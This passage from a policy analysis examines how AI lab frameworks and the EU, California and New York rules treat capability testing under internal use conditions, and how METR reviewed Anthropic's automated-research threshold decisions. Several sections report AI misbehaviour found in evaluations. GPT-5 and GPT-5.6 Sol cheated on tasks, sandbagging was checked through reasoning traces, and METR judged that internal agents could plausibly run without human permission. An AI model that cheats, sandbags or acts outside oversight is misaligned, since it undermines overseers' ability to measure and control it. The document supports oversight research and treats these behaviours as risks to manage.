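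In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, and that the new version would better reflect the environments in which models operate. The company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at or above the level of its Sol model. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it covers. OpenAI also had to pause some of Astra's evaluations until it could move them to more secure systems. Giving a model better tools and fewer restrictions during testing also gives it more ways to do damage, a risk that the current framework hardly considers.

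By September OpenAI had decided that Astra meets the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* bases this on Astra's ability, "with the right tools and access", to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model", so it covers a model together with its scaffold. For cybersecurity, at least, OpenAI has therefore already applied a threshold to a system and not just to weights. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. These are mainly containment, alignment tests and monitoring, and they do not specify whose abilities a capability test should match.

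### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Companies can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. According to a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations.

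Appendix 3.2 of the Code contains the most detailed elicitation rule in any of these texts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as a duty to use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. These methods include fine-tuning the model and changing its scaffold, its tools, its rate limits and the amount of computing it may use during a test. Testers must match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's "expected use context".

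That second requirement goes further than OpenAI's framework, which mentions only the adversary. If a company expects people to use its model as a coding agent that runs for hours, it has to test the model with an equivalent scaffold and tools, even if no attacker is involved. The European Commission's answers to questions about AI agents cite this paragraph of the appendix as one of the provisions that implement the Act's duties on autonomous and agentic use.

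The Code doesn't explicitly say that the "expected use context" includes use by the developer, but there are good reasons to think it does. The appendix does not limit the phrase to customers. It tells companies to work out the context from the systems they plan to integrate the model into and those where similar models already run. A developer that has connected each of its recent models to an internal research system knows more about that integration than about anything its customers will build.

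Measure 7.1 of the Code supports the same reading. It requires companies to report to the EU's AI Office how they have used a model and how they expect it to be used, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It would be strange if a developer had to report its own research as an expected use here but could ignore it as an expected use context elsewhere in the Code. The Code also covers the risk of loss of control. The developer's own use is an obvious setting in which to test for that risk, because a model inside the company may have access to the code that trains its successors.

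The main objection is that the AI Act, the law behind the Code, may not cover internal use. Its duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the EU market. One of the Act's recitals, the introductory statements that guide its interpretation, exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes pre-market testing and some research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* examines arguments for and against applying the law to internal use, and the Act's wording allows either reading.

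These exemptions matter most for a model that a developer never sells. Anthropic's Model 2, for instance, could fall outside the Act if the company used it only for research and that research didn't count as essential to its products. The second condition is debatable when the research produces the next product. If a model is already on the European market, the duties clearly apply, and the remaining question is what counts as its expected use.

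On the better reading, then, a company that sells a model and also runs it in an internal research system has to test it with a scaffold and tools equivalent to that system's. The Code would deal with the conditions gap better than with the model gap, whereas developers' frameworks mostly do the reverse. Even so, the company may not have to match everything its staff have. "Use context" probably does not extend to years of experiment records or the ability to start a large training run. Neither the Commission nor a court has settled the question.

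The Code also covers the June scaffold better than the frameworks do. Companies have to update their report if they have reason to think that the grounds for accepting a model's risk no longer hold, for example because further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute have materially changed its capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Code and California's law, is narrower. Its examples include further post-training, riskier use or integration "into OpenAI's systems", and serious incidents, but not a larger inference budget. However, "OpenAI's systems" could easily include internal ones, which suggests that the company considers internal use of its models as well as use by customers.

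For its most capable models, OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the report. It won't update the report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model it has already assessed. A developer that releases a better model every few months could often rely on the second exception. Skipping the update could be a problem if internal systems continue to run the older model.

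### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess whether their models have capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they manage such risks from internal use of the models. They must also explain how they review these assessments when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

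SB 53 calls for a review when a developer decides to use a model extensively inside the company, which is more than Google commits to in its own framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The law sets no standard for elicitation. Developers must describe their approach and follow it, so a company that openly chose to test with a small budget would comply. The quarterly duty covers "any assessment" the company has made and doesn't prescribe a method, so a thorough study under full internal conditions and a short test with a plain scaffold would both result in a summary.

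SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk creates a further difficulty for the automated research threshold because it does not list faster AI research. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime with little human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer could find that a model had doubled the pace of the company's research and still conclude that this alone was not a catastrophic risk under the law.

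OpenAI interprets its duty on internal use under SB 53 narrowly. It applies the processes in its governance framework to external models, and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". SB 53 mentions a model circumventing oversight as one of the risks that can result from internal use, but OpenAI's wording limits the internal processes to that risk. On that reading, the processes wouldn't cover an employee who used an unfiltered internal model to design a weapon, although SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's own use of a model. The Preparedness Framework may cover some of the omitted risks, since OpenAI presents the two documents as complementary, but that framework is voluntary. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so its *Responsible Scaling Policy* isn't enough to establish how Anthropic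 interprets the law.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to a rule on test conditions. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could become more dangerous if someone ran it with more computing or combined it with other software. This was the only American provision that would have made developers consider larger inference budgets and better scaffolds. The bill also defined deployment to include a developer's own use of its model, except for training and evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with language modelled on SB 53 and removed the testing requirement. The act takes effect in January 2027.

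### When duties start with a release

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how the laws of 2025 handled internal systems. It is often unclear which internal systems the laws cover, one-time assessments miss later changes to those systems, and regulators know much less than the companies do. The first two gaps exist largely because legal duties begin when a system is released.

SB 53 combines public reports at deployment with quarterly summaries sent to a state office. A developer must publish a report with its risk assessments by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a model that only staff use never triggers the report. The quarterly summaries partly make up for this, but they are not public and contain only what the developer chose to assess.

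Starting the duty to test at release made sense when a model's danger came mainly from how customers used it. A release has a set date and a finished version, so regulators know when the duty begins and testers know what to test. An internal system that engineers keep adjusting may have no such date. Each change could be too small to count as a substantial modification, even though several months of changes could together add more capability than a new product would.

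Reports at fixed intervals don't depend on a release date, but they can be slow. Anthropic's average internal lead in 2026 was only about two months of progress, so by the time officials read a quarterly summary, a public model could already have overtaken the internal model described in it.

The federal government's voluntary framework depends on release even more. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. If staff began using a model on 1 March and the company released it on 1 September, government testers would get access on 2 August at the earliest, five months after the first internal use. If the company never plans to release a model, there is no release date from which to count back. The order does not create a licensing requirement, so a developer could offer earlier access but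 would not have to.

Little is publicly known about what the government's testers do with this access. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that the administration was withholding details as of early November. Testers may be insisting on a helpful-only model and a large budget, or they may be using whatever set-up the company provides. Either way, the 30-day limit restricts them, because a test of automated research that includes long experiments would take up much of that time.

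### Required, permitted or left open

None of these texts explicitly requires a developer to determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold by testing it with the scaffold, budget, run length, tools and data that its own staff use. The EU Code comes closest. If its "expected use context" includes the developer's own use, companies that have signed it must test with a scaffold and tools equivalent to those their staff use, at least for models on the European market.

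Google's framework explicitly allows evidence from internal use for its research thresholds. OpenAI's allows it less directly, since the Safety Advisory Group bases its judgement on all the available evidence and testers should use the best scaffolds available. Anthropic's policy neither requires nor rules out internal test conditions. All three companies define at least one research threshold by what happens, or could happen, to their own research, so they almost certainly need some internal evidence. They can choose whether that evidence comes from a controlled test, usage records or staff opinions.

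SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require developers to consider the risks of internal use but do not address test conditions. As far as outsiders can tell, the federal framework does not address them either. An American developer could therefore comply with all the domestic rules and still measure its model's research ability with a plain scaffold and a small budget, as long as it described this method accurately.

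## What happened when Anthropic judged a threshold from its own internal use?

Anthropic's policy lets the company choose its evidence about automated research. In both of its 2026 risk reports so far, it relied heavily on what its own staff saw when using the models, and METR later reviewed both decisions.

### The February survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields and rated the risk from such automation as very low. Opus 4.6 was then Anthropic's most capable model and the one its staff used most.

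Anthropic could not base this conclusion on test scores, because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level Anthropic researcher, within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

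The question was good in that staff could answer from experience of the model under internal conditions, and its allowance for a better scaffold covered a kind of change that most frameworks' triggers for new tests miss. But it also asked them for a forecast, and a researcher who knew exactly what Opus 4.6 had done the week before might have little idea what it would do with better software in May. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge the limits of elicitation for a model they had not used much. Anthropic described the survey in the system card it published with Opus 4.6, so no respondent could have used the finished model for long.

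Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

One of those five had never said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. In the summary of its original review, METR treated this as a significant fault in how Anthropic had presented its evidence. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not answered directly. It dropped the point from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

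### What was wrong with the survey

The answer options were a bigger problem than the miscounted answer. A respondent who thought there was a 45% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague by May would have ticked the same box as one who thought it impossible, so even a unanimous result would have been weak support for a claim of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

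METR also thought the wording could have led staff to understate what the model could do. Anthropic named the survey after ASL-4, the safeguard level at stake, and told participants at the start that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The main question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

The follow-up could have introduced a bias, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. If some people had misread the question and answered too high, and others had misread it and answered too low, Anthropic would have corrected only the high answers. METR rated this a minor issue. It saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

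METR considered the small sample a minor issue too. Asking 160 people would not have helped much if the lowest answer still covered 0 to 50%, or if staff were bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR suspected they were, based on its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. METR objected that ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger, because progress could speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted it to argue for that assumption explicitly.

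### Why METR still agreed

METR nevertheless accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. Other evidence persuaded it, chiefly its own tests of the model and the fact that Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared details of internal use and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

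The public record was available only because Anthropic had released the model. METR finished its review on 27 April, nearly three months after the release, and by then a great many customers had tried Opus 4.6. A model that only staff use has no such record, so a judgment about it would have to rely more on a survey like this one.

Customers' experience is also better evidence about some kinds of research than others. A pharmaceutical company can test whether a released model automates drug research by giving it the company's own data, but no customer can run that test on Anthropic's research.

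### The August decision

Anthropic had changed its threshold by the time it made the next determination. Under the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the baseline for the doubling is the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to the work.

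The pace condition addresses METR's objection, since progress can double in pace while every researcher keeps their job. The replacement condition is much harder to meet than the standard in the February survey, which was about replacing one entry-level researcher, so the "no" answers in February and August were to different questions.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Model 2, which its staff used but customers never received. Anthropic published it on 14 August, the same date as SiliconANGLE's article *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company concluded that its models had not reached the research threshold, but it raised its risk rating from very low in February to low and said it was less confident than before. Anthropic explained in September that its most concrete tests had saturated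 and that it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration.

Anthropic has a newer test of research ability, CoBench. AINauten's *Anthropic Model 2 Defeats Mythos 5 in Internal R&D Tests*, which calls the test "Codebench", reports that Model 2 scored 62.8%, a clear improvement over Mythos 5.

Model 2's score of 62.8% doesn't show how much of a researcher's job it can do, because the tasks it failed might include the ones that matter most, such as deciding which experiment to run. To interpret the score, readers would need to know how Anthropic's researchers do on the same tasks, and what scaffold, budget and tools the model had. A company can base a test on its own research and still run it with a much smaller budget than its researchers use. AINauten also points out that both the benchmark and the result come from Anthropic, so nobody outside the company can compare the result with those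 of other models.

Anthropic can run CoBench before staff start relying on a model, which is a clear advantage over daily use, but daily use still counted for more in its decisions. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the most significant factor, "as with prior models", was its extensive use of the model in its own research and engineering before release. The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's scientists and engineers, especially the more senior ones. Anthropic supported this with examples of real work in which the model fell short of a skilled researcher. It did not run the automated research tasks it had used for Opus 4.6, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

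### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Whether AI progress had doubled in pace was a much closer call. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less definite privately, with a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

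METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that the pace was 1.97 times the old one by one leading indicator. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the pace as roughly double than as less than double. The difference between 1.97 times and double is tiny in practice. In the earlier example of ninefold yearly growth in effective computing, a year at 1.97 times the normal pace would produce about 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold at exactly twice the pace. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two.

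Anthropic's public sentence accurately reflected its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. It also described only the pace so far. The threshold applies if Anthropic "observes or expects" a doubling, so a company just below that pace, with better models on the way, also has to decide whether it expects to reach it.

In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These views are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning. Crossing it is a reason to examine the risk more thoroughly, which might still show that the risk is low.

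Cotra went further and concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted evidence. She also notes that Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the condition on pace.

Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos 5.1 in September had a weakness too. It observed that the model was above the historical trend on the AECI, its general index of ability, but roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview, and it saw no sign of further acceleration. That doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because a company that doubled its pace in the spring and kept to the new pace all summer would show no further acceleration either. Anthropic also argued that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI, but it had redacted many of those measures from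 the August report.

### METR's estimate of the pace

METR's separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

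Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public version of the August report | Below 2 | Its own internal evidence |
| Anthropic, private version | Just below 2, plausibly above | The same, with more detail |
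| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 | One leading indicator |
| METR's main index estimate, autumn 2026 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | AECI scores since October 2025 |
| METR's overall judgement, October 2026 | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) | Scores, internal data and interviews |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty. Brinsa reports that METR found most of these choices fitted the data about equally well.

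Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. He thinks someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that argument much harder. An outsider who judged the threshold from released models alone would therefore have been misled by the model gap, regardless of the size of the conditions gap.

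The choice of baseline could instead make the estimated speedup too high. One explanation METR considered is that Anthropic's progress looked unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, so an unusually slow period should not be part of the baseline. If METR's baseline includes one, the new pace would be less than 1.9 times the baseline Anthropic's policy defines.

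### How much of the doubling AI has to cause

Anthropic and its critics may also disagree about how much AI must contribute for the threshold to be met. Cotra reads the policy as requiring that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible reason. In September, Anthropic said it had not observed a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". This could mean that AI's contribution alone must double the pace, which is a stricter test.

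METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. If progress is now twice as fast as before, that share means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. The threshold would then be met on the looser reading but not on the stricter one.

If AI's share of the speedup stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one (1 + 1/0.8) before AI alone had doubled it. That is well within METR's range. The 80% is a rough guess, and it applies to October. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share may have been smaller in July, the date Anthropic's report covers.

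Anthropic could remove this ambiguity by adding a sentence to its policy. Until it does, two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the company has crossed its threshold.

### When staff say they are faster

Staff estimates of their own speed are the easiest evidence to collect under internal conditions, but they are hard to convert into a pace of progress. Anthropic employees, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

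A similar dispute arose earlier in the year over a claimed fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff do four hours of work for every hour, without tiring, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thought this very unlikely.

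By Cotra's reasoning, a 12-fold gain at work could accompany only a doubling of progress. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and training runs keep growing at their old rate, the contribution from algorithms has to triple for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Allowing for uncertainty about the total and about AI's share in it, Cotra assumes that AI has made algorithms improve two to three times as fast.

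Finding better algorithms also takes both researchers' labour, L, and computing for experiments, C. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally:

rate of improvement = L^½ × C^½

If C stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research moves faster, so Cotra estimates that the necessary gain is about tenfold, close to what the staff reported.

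The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result depends heavily on the assumed exponents. If labour's exponent were 0.3 and computing's 0.7, the same two- to threefold rate would take 10 to 39 times as much labour, even before allowing for ideas running out. The Slack figure is compatible with a doubling of progress but can't establish one, because a researcher who now sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait a week for chips to run it on.

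A controlled experiment doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered a single task, compared one model with another rather than with unaided work, and was too small to show whether a whole company would progress faster.

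### The timing of evidence from real use

Daily use of its own models gives Anthropic evidence that no benchmark provides. Its researchers use the models with the company's own code, computing and tools on the work the research threshold covers, so nobody has to guess which scaffold or budget would be realistic. They also notice failures that an automatic grader would miss, such as a model that completes an experiment but misjudges whether the result is interesting.

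But a developer can gather this evidence only once its staff are using the model. A developer can test whether a model helps with biological weapons before any novice gets access to it. With automated research, the staff who supply the evidence are also the users the threshold is about. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it and used Mythos 5.1 extensively before deciding that it was below the threshold. If staff had found that Mythos 5.1 could replace them, the company would already have been using it.

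Measuring the pace of progress takes even longer, because it requires comparing several models. METR had about a year of scores since the apparent change in October 2025, but its estimate was still imprecise. Its review of the July models came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date they were judged on. By then Anthropic had newer models on sale and in internal use.

Daily use also can't separate the conditions gap from the model gap. A researcher who gets more done in September than in June may have a better model, a better scaffold, more computing power or more practice. Anthropic can judge whether the pace of its research has doubled without separating these causes, but it needs to separate them to know whether a new scaffold could take an existing model over the threshold, or whether a model's failures come from the software around it.

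Evaluators can test a model through a programming interface earlier, but those tests mainly help them judge whether it could replace researchers. To measure how fast Anthropic is progressing, they need the company's own records. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged, partly from information Anthropic had supplied, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) tested what became Mythos 5.2 in a similar way and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. When it published that result in November, it referred readers to its later assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

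Outsiders can check very little of those records. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that they made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, could demand an outside audit of the August report but had not done so.

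Some better evidence would be easy to collect. In its spring review, METR asked Anthropic to state what access survey participants had to a model and for how long, which would at least show what conditions their answers were based on. METR also suggested tracking how efficient the company's algorithms become over time and how much it spends on each input to research. These figures might show a change in pace before staff could agree that one had occurred.

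## How much of the internal conditions can outside evaluators see?

Outside evaluators usually get a developer's model and some facts about how its staff use it, but rarely the scaffold, private code and computing resources that staff use with it. METR's work since 2025 covers most of the range of access, from released models it tested without the developer's help to the best internal models of four companies.

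### Mostly the model

Anyone can test a released model without the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several such tests from 2025, of DeepSeek and Alibaba Qwen models. These tests can measure what customers get, but they can't show whether the developer has a stronger model or a better scaffold.

For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR could also read the model's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Traces help evaluators detect sandbagging, because a model that fails on purpose may write that it is doing so. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the traces helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging. The review also caught the model cheating in many cases.

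OpenAI also completed an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Lucas Sato said on the forum LessWrong that METR had left details of the checklist and its specific language out of the public report, and that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions. Readers therefore can't tell whether the checklist covered OpenAI's internal scaffold or budgets.

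In November 2025 METR judged a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk improvement with no important changes to its architecture or training incentives. Someone who can only send requests to a model can't observe its architecture or training incentives, so a conclusion like this has to rely partly on what the developer says.

### Ten days with Mythos 5.1

Anthropic supplied much more information about Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) had access to the model, with its reasoning visible, for ten business days before its release in September. METR also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire. It interviewed a member of the Anthropic team that gathers information on AI research.

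METR relied mainly on this information and on what it knew about earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement. In one test, Sunlight, an agent carried out open-ended research and wrote a report. Another was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget. The short access period restricts what such tests can show about long runs. If a project took an agent five days, METR could start many copies at once, but would have time to improve its scaffold and try again only once or twice.

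The benchmark scores add a lot of evidence about the model, but how much they reveal about internal conditions depends on the scaffold and budget used for each one. If Anthropic ran its benchmarks with modest token limits, many of the scores could be too low for the same reason, and having more of them would not correct the error.

Anthropic assessed that the model's effect on internal research was in line with current trends, and wrote in its system card that METR's findings were consistent with this assessment. The agreement is weaker support for the assessment because METR relied heavily on Anthropic's own information. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR drafted it and approved the final text.

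Later that month METR (2026) had another ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Both questions concern work inside the company, but METR had to run its capability tests from outside. METR said it had not set out to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold.

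### A guide to the developer's scaffold

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), raw reasoning traces and answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). OpenAI also provided a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, a scaffold that nearly everyone at the company uses, which could help a tester get closer to the staff's own set-up. OpenAI did not provide private code, experiment records or time on its research cluster.

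Even with this access, METR could not measure Sol's time horizon reliably, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. The estimated 50% horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied heavily on OpenAI's own benchmark scores, along with the long-term trend. These suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, and METR judged on that basis that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

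### The best internal models of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was based on the broadest access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read those models' raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.

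METR also ran its own tests, and its *Progress Report March* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have begun operating on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have withstood a serious effort to stop them.

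The table summarises what METR reported receiving in each case, ordered roughly from least to most.

| Evaluation | Model | Information from the developer | Internal scaffold, budget or private tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Qwen, June 2025 | Released models | None | None |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Model before release, with reasoning traces | Assurance checklist | None reported |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Model before release, with visible reasoning, for ten business days | Questionnaire, interview and 212 benchmark scores | None reported |
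| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final and "railfree" versions, with raw reasoning | Questionnaire answers and benchmark scores | Guide to setting up Codex |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Best internal models of four companies, with raw reasoning | Non-public facts about capabilities, use, monitoring and pace | None reported for capability tests |

An evaluator with this kind of access can measure the model gap but not the conditions gap. A company may tell evaluators that its agents work overnight on its private code, but the evaluators can't find out how much the code helps the agents without running tests that use it.

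Developers can give outsiders more access than this. One METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test safeguards. A similar visit could let an evaluator run capability tests with the company's own tools.

### What the companies could withhold

METR calls its four-company study a pilot that "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone, so readers can't tell whether other companies started and left. A company with alarming facts to hide would have had the most reason to leave, so the published results could make the industry look safer than it was.

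The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this judgement was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. These could easily include a typical token budget or the usual number of agents on a project, which might hardly affect a general conclusion about risk but matter a great deal to someone designing a capability test.

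Participants saw a draft a week before publication. METR sent it to notify them, not to ask for approval, but it made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments. OpenAI had more power over the evaluation of Sol a month later, because it had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says the review did not change its conclusions. METR still warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

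Evaluators also depend on companies to invite them back. METR takes no payment for this work, but it has accepted free tokens from several developers. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced which redactions it contested. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons is understandable, but it prevents readers from seeing whether one developer's staff work under much stronger conditions than another's.

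The terms have since improved in one respect. For its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material, so readers could learn that most of the best evidence was missing.

### Assessing a company at intervals

METR designed the four-company study to assess each company as a whole and to be repeatable at intervals, independently of any release. This design suits internal conditions better than a pre-release test does, partly because developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April.

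A test timed to that announcement would have come near the end of those weeks. The four-company study covered 16 February to 16 March, when Anthropic's staff already had an early version. Regular assessments can also cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which will never be released and so would be missed by tests timed to releases.

An assessment of the whole company can also cover changes outside the model, such as a better scaffold. Evaluators can use months of records showing which tasks staff gave to agents and how often the agents failed. A tester given access to one model shortly before release has much less of this evidence. In its evaluation of Sol, METR said that checking whether models are merely learning to hide misbehaviour better also takes deep access to internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide.

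METR considers periodic assessment much more promising than single-model tests for risks from misalignment. The same reasoning applies to automated research, because that risk also depends on how the company uses its models. It applies less well to biological weapons, because novices get access to a model only once it is released.

Periodic assessments can also be slow. METR published its four-company report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and did not plan to repeat the assessment until late 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and began using Model 2. With assessments this far apart, staff could adopt a model and replace it with a better one before an evaluator saw either.

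### Disclosing the conditions

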